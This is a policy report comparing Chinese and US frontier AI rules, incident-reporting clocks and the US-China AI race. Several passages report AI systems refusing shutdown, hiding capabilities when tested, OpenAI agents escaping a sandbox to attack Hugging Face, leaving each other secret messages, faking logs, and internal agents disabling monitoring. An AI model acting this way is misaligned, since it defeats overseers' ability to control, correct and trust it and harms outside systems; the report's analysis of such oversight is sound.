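The Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official Chinese account of AI risk. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre issued version 2.0 in September 2025, with contributions from research institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The CAC called it a "technical document" in its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

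Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 went well beyond its 2024 predecessor on catastrophic risk. It warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends that developers keep sensitive data on those subjects out of training. It also calls for humans to "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and adds a governance principle on preventing loss of control that version 1.0 lacked. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website.

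TC260's Framework 3.0, from September 2026, is more concrete. It includes a box of reported incidents in which models refused to shut down, hid their capabilities once they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real outside systems to get better scores. The last closely matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier. A second box covers cyberattacks that AI agents start by themselves. The framework also calls for research into agreed principles on catastrophic risk, which suggests that TC260 does not think such principles exist yet. The same paragraph makes promoting innovation the "first priority".

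China usually turns guidance into obligations through technical standards. Within four months of the release of version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it. By autumn 2025, regulators had finished and were enforcing some of them, on labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by the system's intelligence, use and scale.

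Progress on frontier risk has been slower. TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risk only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The committee set up a working group on AI safety in early 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* expected an updated list of standards to be among the group's first tasks. The committee has also published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 security threats. The report concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

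### What Chinese companies have promised

Some Chinese developers have made safety promises abroad as well as at home. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. The signatories included Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now called Z.ai. By December 2025 twelve companies worldwide had published such a policy, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists no Chinese company among them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise, though it called compliance elsewhere "patchy" too.

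The domestic pledge of December 2024 came from a programme of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In July 2025 companies renewed it with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second. Thirteen companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents. Regulators cannot fine a company for breaking any of these commitments.

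The July 2025 round took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The association hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, but it has no regulatory power over developers. Geopolitechs expected WAICO to replace it as China's main body for AI safety governance, while the CAC kept its own domestic system.

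The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than the companies. In July 2025 it published a framework with Concordia AI that sets two thresholds for each kind of risk. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed further. The laboratory then tested recent frontier models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and AI research without human control. Some had reached the yellow zone, but none had crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026).

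The laboratory's rule about red lines is stricter than anything in Chinese law. But the laboratory cannot impose it on DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the companies with the most widely used Chinese models have not adopted it.

### How developers behave in practice

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The grades for six of the nine companies show the pattern.

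| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, a category that includes watermarking, privacy and performance on safety benchmarks. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that do little more than Chinese law requires. The panel similarly found that none of the three had published a safety framework and that their ratings largely reflected "the Chinese regulatory environment". It also criticised them for leaving their strategy for highly advanced AI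 entirely to the government.

The grades depend on weights the reviewers chose themselves. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy. Companies outside China also scored poorly. The French company Mistral came last, and no company scored above D+ on existential safety.

Chinese testers have also found problems. CAICT runs safety tests for companies that register, and it extended its benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers the earlier round, which found high risks but left most models unnamed, so customers could not use the results to avoid dangerous products and companies had less reason to fear a bad result. Another set of evaluations by a state-affiliated think tank, summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, found that most of the coding models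 tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

American assessments are harsher. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, examined seven Chinese developers and concluded that their systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. It also reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is useful evidence of how easily an attacker could hijack such an agent, but it is little evidence of whether the model would deceive its operators or resist being shut down.

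Concordia AI monitors four kinds of catastrophic risk in models from 15 developers around the world, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Its 2026 headlines, collected in its *AI Safety in China*, include improving safeguards against misuse, stagnating safety on loss of control and, in August, risk scores that had risen severalfold. Because the sample also includes American models, these trends cannot show that Chinese developers are doing worse.

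The same newsletter has reported some changes at Chinese companies since June. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance created a safety department and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi model for cyber offence. These changes came too late for the index, so the next one may look better. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on a visit to the July conference, still found that Chinese frontier labs generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Several of its sources blamed American chip restrictions for leaving labs with less computing power for testing.

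### Concern, diplomacy or control?

Observers explain the gap between the statements and the rules in three main ways. The most generous explanation is that Chinese leaders worry about catastrophic risk but their rules have not caught up yet. The best evidence for this is the change in documents written for domestic use. Sheehan and Singer point out that the CAC released Framework 2.0 at its own cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a plan for spreading AI through the economy. If the government talked about loss of control only to impress foreigners, it would have presented the framework at the UN.

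Chinese leaders also have a selfish reason to worry, because an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that nobody can safely accelerate on a highway without working brakes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that he called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. A memo from MIRI, an American research institute that favours international limits on advanced AI, traces similar signals back to 2017. MIRI compiled the memo to show that Beijing is open to cooperation, so it is useful as a list of statements but is weak evidence of whether officials act on them.

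A more sceptical explanation is that the statements are mainly diplomacy, aimed at countries not closely aligned with the US. Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to the Global South's call. At its launch he also promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Countries without a frontier developer gain more from cheap models and training than from a rule on circuit breakers, and their membership in WAICO gives China partners when governments argue over standards.

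Framework 3.0 fits this account better than its predecessor did. It names WAICO as a platform for cooperation and lists other countries' export controls among the risks of AI. TC260 released it shortly before Xi travelled to Washington. The day after its release, a foreign ministry spokesperson cited it when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers, and added that "no single country or enterprise" could solve the problem alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

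The third explanation is that "safety" here means political control. Almost all of China's binding rules on chatbots serve content control at least in part, and the CAC built its reputation on policing the internet. OhmyNews notes that Framework 3.0 lists threats to state ideology and "cognitive warfare" next to the risks that worry American legislators, and that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty. In November 2025 the Politburo held another session, on the online environment. CSET's introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concludes that Xi seems to see AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. CNAS found that Chinese models were aligning more closely with the Party's ideology with every release.

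### Evidence that would separate them

All three explanations can be partly true, since one framework can serve a worried engineer, a diplomat and a censor. But they lead to different predictions, some of which can be checked.

China's AI policy texts include passages on biological weapons and on models that cheat in tests, and these passages have become longer and more specific each year. Political control alone would not require them, and diplomacy alone does not easily explain why the frameworks are also written for a domestic audience. This is fairly good evidence that at least some of the officials and experts who draft China's AI policy take catastrophic risk seriously.

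The evidence that China's leadership gives frontier risk much priority is weaker. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The American visitors to the 2026 conference found regulators still focused on information security and content.

The speed of rule-making offers a rough measure. Chinese regulators issued final rules on algorithms twelve months after the Party's December 2020 call for them, and rules on deepfakes took 23 months. More than 28 months after the Party leadership's July 2024 call to supervise AI *anquan*, no binding rule sets tests for large-scale threats. The comparison is slightly unfair, because regulators knew how to check a label and nobody yet has a reliable test for loss of control. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic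 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that in both countries the bodies able to evaluate frontier models are not the ones with authority.

A better test of China's commitment is probably whether it accepts rules that require a sacrifice. Content rules require little from the state and protect the Party, so they are not evidence that it takes catastrophic risk seriously. Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would hurt Chinese companies that have won users around the world by giving their best models away. TC260's drafters have written that users can strip the safeguards from such models and that developers cannot repair every copy afterwards. Yet the government still broadly supports open release, and its new export controls exempt technology that is already open source. If China's leaders put catastrophic risk first, they would have to at least consider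 holding back the most capable of these models.

Chinese officials have started drafting a mandatory standard on AI agents, which could provide clearer evidence of whether China is serious about frontier risk. It would be hard to explain the standard as censorship or diplomacy if it requires developers to test whether an agent can be shut down and covers agents that companies use only internally. A standard limited to identity checks, data leaks and forbidden content would make it harder to argue that China is serious about frontier risk.

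## Which country regulates a frontier model more strictly?

Neither country is stricter in every respect. China is stricter about public chatbots, which a company must test and file with regulators before release. California and New York are stricter about catastrophic risk and about models that a company uses only internally. No binding rule in either country requires a company to prove that a frontier model is safe from catastrophic misuse before training or releasing it.

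A hypothetical company shows where the differences arise. It earned $600 million last year and has engineers in San Francisco, New York City and Shanghai, so the laws of each place can apply to it at every stage, from training to release. In early 2027, once New York's RAISE Act is in force, the company trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It uses the model internally from April to June, then releases a chatbot in California, New York and Shanghai on 1 July.

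### From training to release

Both states class the company as a large frontier developer when training starts, because its revenue exceeds $500 million. It must publish and follow a safety framework. New York also requires the company to have a disclosure statement on file before training starts, under the State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act.

China's generative AI measures do not apply yet because the public cannot use the model, but the ethics review measures might. According to Legal 500, models with a significant impact on public opinion may need review by outside experts, and a general chatbot could count as such a model. The company should also screen its training data now, because the safety standard for the Shanghai launch covers that data and replacing it later would mean retraining the model.

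The two countries differ most during the three months of internal use. California and New York both require the framework to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the risk that the model evades oversight. The company must also send both states the confidential risk summary, normally every three months. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets the company set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while New York's regulator has to agree to the change. If the company chose six months in California, it could release the chatbot before the state received any summary. Chinese AI rules require no filing or regular report in this period.

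On 1 July the company can publish one transparency report for both states and open the chatbot the same morning. In Shanghai it must by then have finished its safety assessment, its algorithm filing and the separate filing for the generative AI service. If Shanghai's officials take as long as Beijing's, about two months on average, it has to file by the end of April, only a month into internal use. None of the five groups of risks in the Chinese test covers whether the chatbot could help someone build a weapon.

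### After the release

In August a thief copies the model's weights from the company's servers. Neither state requires a report, because nobody was hurt. China's cybersecurity incident rules might require one within hours if the company kept the weights on a network in China and lost enough money.

Suppose instead that the company hid an incident it had to report. California could sue it for up to $1 million, and New York could sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The highest fine under China's Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, and Chinese regulators can also fine the responsible staff up to 1 million yuan each. If the incident also involved a serious breach of China's personal data law, the fine could reach 5% of turnover, which for this company is $30 million.

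| Stage | California | New York | China | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Published safety framework; no permission needed | Same, plus a disclosure statement | No AI filing; general data law and perhaps ethics review | New York |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summary, on a schedule the company can set | Confidential risk summary, on a schedule the regulator accepts | No filing or regular report | New York |
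| Release | Transparency report by the same day; no approval | Same | Safety assessment and two filings before launch, then labels; no test for catastrophic risk | China |
| Theft of weights, no injuries | No report | No report | Report within 4 hours if the loss in China is large enough | China |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, through a court | Up to 10 million yuan, more under data law; suspension of the service | China |

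Federal law adds no binding AI safety duty at any of these stages. The FRONTIER Act would add such duties, with heavier ones for companies that spend enough on AI.

In the table, China is stricter at three of the five stages, but that count would mislead anyone interested mainly in catastrophic risk. At release, China is strict about what the chatbot tells its users. Its rules on theft and its highest fines come from laws on networks and personal data, which would apply to a bank in much the same way.

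### Four incident clocks

US and Chinese laws overlap most on incident reporting, so the reporting deadlines are easy to compare. The Chinese deadline comes from measures the CAC issued in September 2025 (Inside Privacy, 2025).

| Rule | First report due | What counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | In force since January 2026 |
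| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as California | In force from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Also theft of weights or loss of control without injury | Not passed |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | 4 hours after discovery | "Relatively major" network incidents in China, such as a leak of a million people's data or direct losses above 5 million yuan | In force since November 2025 |

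Suppose the company's model slips out of its control, damages a hospital's computers and injures a patient, and the danger has passed by the time anyone notices. An engineer has good evidence of this at noon on 1 September, and the company confirms it on 5 September. New York's reporting deadline is noon on 4 September, and the federal bill would set the same one. California's is 16 September, or 20 September if the company can persuade a court that it "discovered" the incident only when it confirmed it. If the hospital is in Shanghai and the losses are above the threshold, someone there has to file a report by 4 p.m. on 1 September.

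China also requires more reports. A full report is due within 72 hours, and an analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. In California and New York, a company can choose whether to amend its first report. Prompt and honest reporting can reduce or remove the penalty in China, according to Inside Privacy.

The Chinese measures apply to the operator of the damaged network, in this example the hospital. They depend on how much damage occurred, not on whether an AI model caused it. If a model deceived its developer to avoid monitoring but did no damage, the Chinese reporting deadline would not start, though California's could.

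None of the American laws requires the company to tell the public about an incident. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. New York's first such report is due in 2028.

### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much depends on the definition of an incident. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

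Only one of the three American rules, California's, was in force. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency services office, told state lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. The law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

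That account leaves out incidents in which a model deceives its developer. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to those incidents, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception. Mission Local reports that the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. So there is a reasonable argument that OpenAI owed the state a report, if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. No court has considered that argument, and the office that receives the reports evidently disagrees with it.

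A later disclosure fits the definition better. The Associated Press reports that in October OpenAI described agents deployed inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were not in a test, so the exclusion would not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a greater catastrophic risk.

New York's law would have raised the same questions but given OpenAI less time to answer them. If OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests by 16 July, its deadline would have been 19 July in New York, two days before it announced the attack, and 31 July in California. Because OpenAI announced the attack well within California's 15 days, a shorter deadline there would have changed little, and a wider definition would have mattered much more.

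The FRONTIER Act has that wider definition and might have covered earlier events as well as the attack. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If that gave it reason to believe it had lost control of a model, a report would have been due weeks before the attack. But the U.S. House text does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that an agent that misbehaves in a test environment is still under control. That argument would matter for most of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI has reported to California's attorney general.

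China's rules would have required nothing, because they appear to cover only incidents inside the country. If a Chinese developer's agents had attacked a Chinese platform, the platform would have had four hours to report the attack if the leak or the losses were large enough. The developer would have had to report damage to its own network on the same terms. Neither would have had to report that a model had escaped from a test.

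Americans disagree about whether a stricter state law would have helped. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. It would have required yearly outside audits and a shutdown switch. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. His claim is plausible for the audits, but a shutdown switch helps only a company that knows it has lost control, and OpenAI apparently did not know.

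In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Fortune, 2026). The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would probably still not cover an escape that threatened only the developer's own systems, although such an escape could be the early warning a regulator most needs.

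### Why the two systems differ

China regulates services based on their audience, while the frontier laws regulate developers based on their size. If the invented company had earned $400 million instead of $600 million, it would have been exempt from nearly all its duties in California and New York, but its duties in Shanghai would have been the same. A ten-person start-up with a small model has to file in China if it offers a public chatbot, while a giant company that never released its model would not.

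China's approach covers many more products, and it suits risks that come from what a chatbot tells large numbers of people. It works poorly for frontier risk, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The American approach covers the period before release but misses smaller companies, some of which may eventually train equally capable models.

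Chinese officials can also hold up a filing, and they can order a service offline without going to court. California's attorney general has to go to court to enforce the state's law, which gives the state no way to delay a release. The FRONTIER Act would bring the two systems closer by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts, according to the summary from Lori Trahan's office. China's filing rules give companies no comparable protection.

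The American laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, so outsiders can check whether they do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with a new model weeks after the law took effect. China's rules require no published framework, so a Chinese watchdog would have much less to check. The United States also has more officials who can sue or investigate. Fifteen states joined a demand for information from OpenAI after the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General).

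A published framework may still go unenforced. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Chinese regulators, by contrast, could cite the results of their 2026 enforcement campaign.

Sheehan disagrees with commentators who dismiss China's rules because the Party can ignore them, and the weight those rules deserve in this comparison depends partly on who is right. The example of the invented company supports Sheehan, since it cannot open its chatbot in Shanghai until it has filed, whatever the Party might do in another case. The critics have a stronger point about predictability. A company in California can read nearly all its duties under SB 53 in one statute and ask a court what they mean. In Shanghai, its duties also depend on how officials apply a standard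 that is formally only recommended, and officials can become stricter or more lenient without changing its text.

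## Would state AI laws cost the United States its lead over China?

State laws on frontier models probably would not cause the United States to lose its lead over China. They cost the leading developers very little, and the American lead depends mainly on chips and on how easily Chinese companies can learn from American models. State laws on the use of AI cost businesses more, but few of those businesses build frontier models.

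Supporters of preemption have invoked China since the moratorium, when Cruz put "Beating China in the AI Race" in the title of his summary. In January 2026 a coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), told Congress that regulatory fragmentation threatened national security. The argument needs three premises:

- **State laws slow frontier developers by a meaningful amount.** The trade group CCIA warns of a market so fragmented that AI "deployment, adoption, and innovation slow to a crawl".
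- **The delay passes the lead to China.** David Sacks, one of the White House advisers who backed the moratorium, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.
- **Chinese developers do not bear comparable costs.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assumes this even though he wants to slow AI development. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him.

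### What the $600 billion estimate measures

The figure industry cites most, $600 billion, comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, started from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. He multiplied each year's extra output by 17.3%, the average share of the economy that the federal government collects in taxes, and credited the whole amount to preemption.

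That is correct only if state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to the economy for ten years. Wagener claims only that they would push "most" of the benefits beyond that period, and he offers no evidence for that either. If state laws reduced the growth by a tenth, the same method would give an estimate of $56 billion.

The other $39 billion is savings on federal contracts. Wagener assumed, without giving a source, that uniform rules would raise the use of AI in professional services by 20%. In another calculation, CCIA put the extra tax revenue at about $204 billion, so the total depends heavily on the starting assumptions. All these figures concern how fast businesses adopt AI, and even if they were right, they would be of little use for estimating how fast OpenAI or Anthropic can build a better model.

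CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, using a list that the National Conference of State Legislatures updated on 10 July. The Stanford count of AI regulations quoted in the moratorium debate was also 131, but it covered the years since 2016, so the two counts must define an AI law differently. CCIA did not sort the bills by subject, so its count doesn't show what share concerned frontier models. But none of the 131 can have been aimed specifically at frontier safety, because California enacted the first such law that September. If the three frontier laws that states have passed since July were added, they would make up about 2% of the total.

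Wagener also assumes that every new state law will conflict with another state's. He gives only hypothetical examples, such as a firm whose California and Texas offices cannot use the same AI tool together.

### What compliance costs

The best available comparison for the frontier laws is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the department every quarter. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports the official estimate of a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce called that estimate far too low.

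Rinehart, who preferred a pause on state laws, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. The highest estimate was 1,140 hours in the first year, about seven months of one person's work. An executive at a payments company put the yearly cost at up to $815,500. That is 0.16% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that California counts as large.

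The state laws probably cost companies more than the federal rule would have, because they require more, including a published safety framework and, in Illinois, a yearly audit. But the cost would have to be many times higher to slow a company of that size. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed and that the modest ones that passed "mirror industrial practice".

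Laws on the use of AI are more expensive in total because they reach so many businesses. California's official study of its privacy rules on automated decisions estimated a first-year cost of $21,874 to $32,810 per business and $835 million overall. Rinehart argues that small firms will pay more because they have to hire outsiders. At market rates, a first risk assessment under the same rules would cost $17,760 instead of the official $6,768.

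His ten-year totals are less convincing. He estimates from the official numbers that the rule on automated decisions would cost $18 billion to $28 billion. But the study's first-year cost, plus its estimate of $125 million to $250 million for each later year, comes to about $3 billion at most.

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of Colorado's 2024 AI act, cites a projection that it would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody can check the projection against results.

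Banks, landlords and employers would pay much of this cost. If that led them to buy less AI, frontier developers could have less money to build their next models. This is the most plausible way for state laws to slow frontier AI development, but none of these estimates measures the effect.

### How far behind is China?

The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

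Estimates of the US lead in 2026 differ widely. In the spring, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body within the standards agency NIST, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. In July the Beijing company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's recent flagship in one popular ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the US lead had collapsed. Within a week, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

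In October, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts reported that the gap between US and Chinese models on the LiveBench benchmark had shrunk from 15% to 3% during the year (The Straits Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*). By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). The firm behind that index had just changed its method, which explains some of the difference.

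A percentage gap in test scores is a poor measure of a lead in time. The top American and Chinese models scored 83.4 and 81.1 on LiveBench, but a test on which the best models all do well may no longer separate them. Six or seven months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead in publicly available models. The real lead is probably longer, because American labs often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months for this.

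### Chips, distillation, talent and money

The largest American advantage is computing power. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs. Based on past trends, this gap alone should put China about 13 months behind.

Export controls help keep the advantage that large. The November rule on overseas data centres has already affected Chinese plans. Z.ai's next flagship was due in November and may slip to 2027. If Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects a year or more between major releases, up from six months. Unnamed people gave both accounts to Reuters, whose report appeared in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

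Federal decisions can also shrink the US lead. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. The administration later approved sales of H200 chips to China, though Beijing limited the effect by telling Chinese companies to hold off buying them. If every month of the lead counts, decisions like these are a bigger concern than a reporting deadline in a California law.

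Distillation helps explain why China is only six or seven months behind. In Senate testimony, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) defined it as prompting one model for outputs that developers use to train another. She cited an Anthropic report that three Chinese firms had done this using more than 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation. The Institute for Progress estimates that the practice recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months.

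Others think this exaggerates the importance of distillation. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) calls it "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress, and Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to a new architecture. But the people who spoke to Reuters said that new American safeguards against distillation had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, which is fairly good evidence that distillation matters to some developers.

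The United States also has an advantage in talent and money. Qian cites research finding that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. She says pay at leading Chinese labs is roughly an eighth of the American level. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. State laws could reduce investment if investors came to expect lower profits, but the laws have little bearing on the other advantages.

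### What would an American delay do?

Sacks's remark implies that each month the United States loses is a month China gains. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Part of China's capability is home-grown and would keep improving. The rest comes from American models, chips and secrets, and would improve more slowly if American progress slowed.

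ChinaTalk argues that limits on American labs' computing power, or on using AI to automate research, would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. It argues that longer waits before public release would probably leave the true gap about the same, because Chinese labs would also wait longer for new models to learn from.

The Institute for Progress estimate can be used to roughly convert money into time. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. A state law that reduced an American developer's computing power by a tenth would set it back by about two weeks. A reduction of 0.16%, the share in the payments executive's estimate, would set it back by less than a day.

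This conversion leaves out nonfinancial delays, such as waiting for a permit, but none of the three frontier laws requires a permit. It also relies on past trends, and a small delay could compound if AI systems begin to speed up AI research dramatically.

If the sceptics about distillation are right, a long delay in American releases would also be riskier than ChinaTalk suggests, because it would hurt Chinese labs less. That is a good argument against a law that delayed every model by six months, but no state has passed such a law.

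### Do Chinese rules slow Chinese developers?

For public chatbots, the third premise is wrong. Chinese developers have to test a service and file it with regulators before launch, and no American state requires either.

There is little evidence that Chinese regulation slows Chinese AI developers. The people who described the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot blamed American safeguards and chip rules. The Reuters report does not mention Chinese regulation, but it was about American measures, so the omission is weak evidence. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Filing in Beijing takes about two months, so Z.ai may file early or update a service it has already filed. Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 large language models in China, so the rules have not kept the market small either.

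Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier under binding rules, including checks before launch. The same rules could still hinder American developers. Chinese labs may have handled the burden because they were following others, and a company that has to find new methods first might have less capacity to spare. China's tests also concern content problems, which developers can often fix with filters, whereas nobody knows how long a convincing test for loss of control would take.

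The premise is mostly true for catastrophic risk, because China has no binding rules comparable to SB 53. American developers therefore bear a cost that their Chinese rivals avoid, but the evidence above suggests it is small.

### Small firms and stolen models

Supporters of preemption have a better case on small firms, which cannot spread the cost of following many states' laws over billions in revenue. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* adds that some state proposals impose costs on out-of-state developers "often with unclear in-state benefits". A small firm today could also become a frontier developer in five years.

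A common federal standard for uses of AI would address this problem. The FRONTIER Act would do little to address it, because it would leave most state laws on AI use in place.

Opponents of preemption can also argue that state laws could help protect the American lead over China. A thief who copied a leading model's weights would get in one night what distillation recovers only in part, erasing a lead measured in months. If the state laws' requirement to publish and follow a security plan prevented even one such theft, it would help the American lead far more than the hours companies spend complying would hurt it. It is uncertain whether the requirement would prevent a theft, because the companies write the plans themselves.

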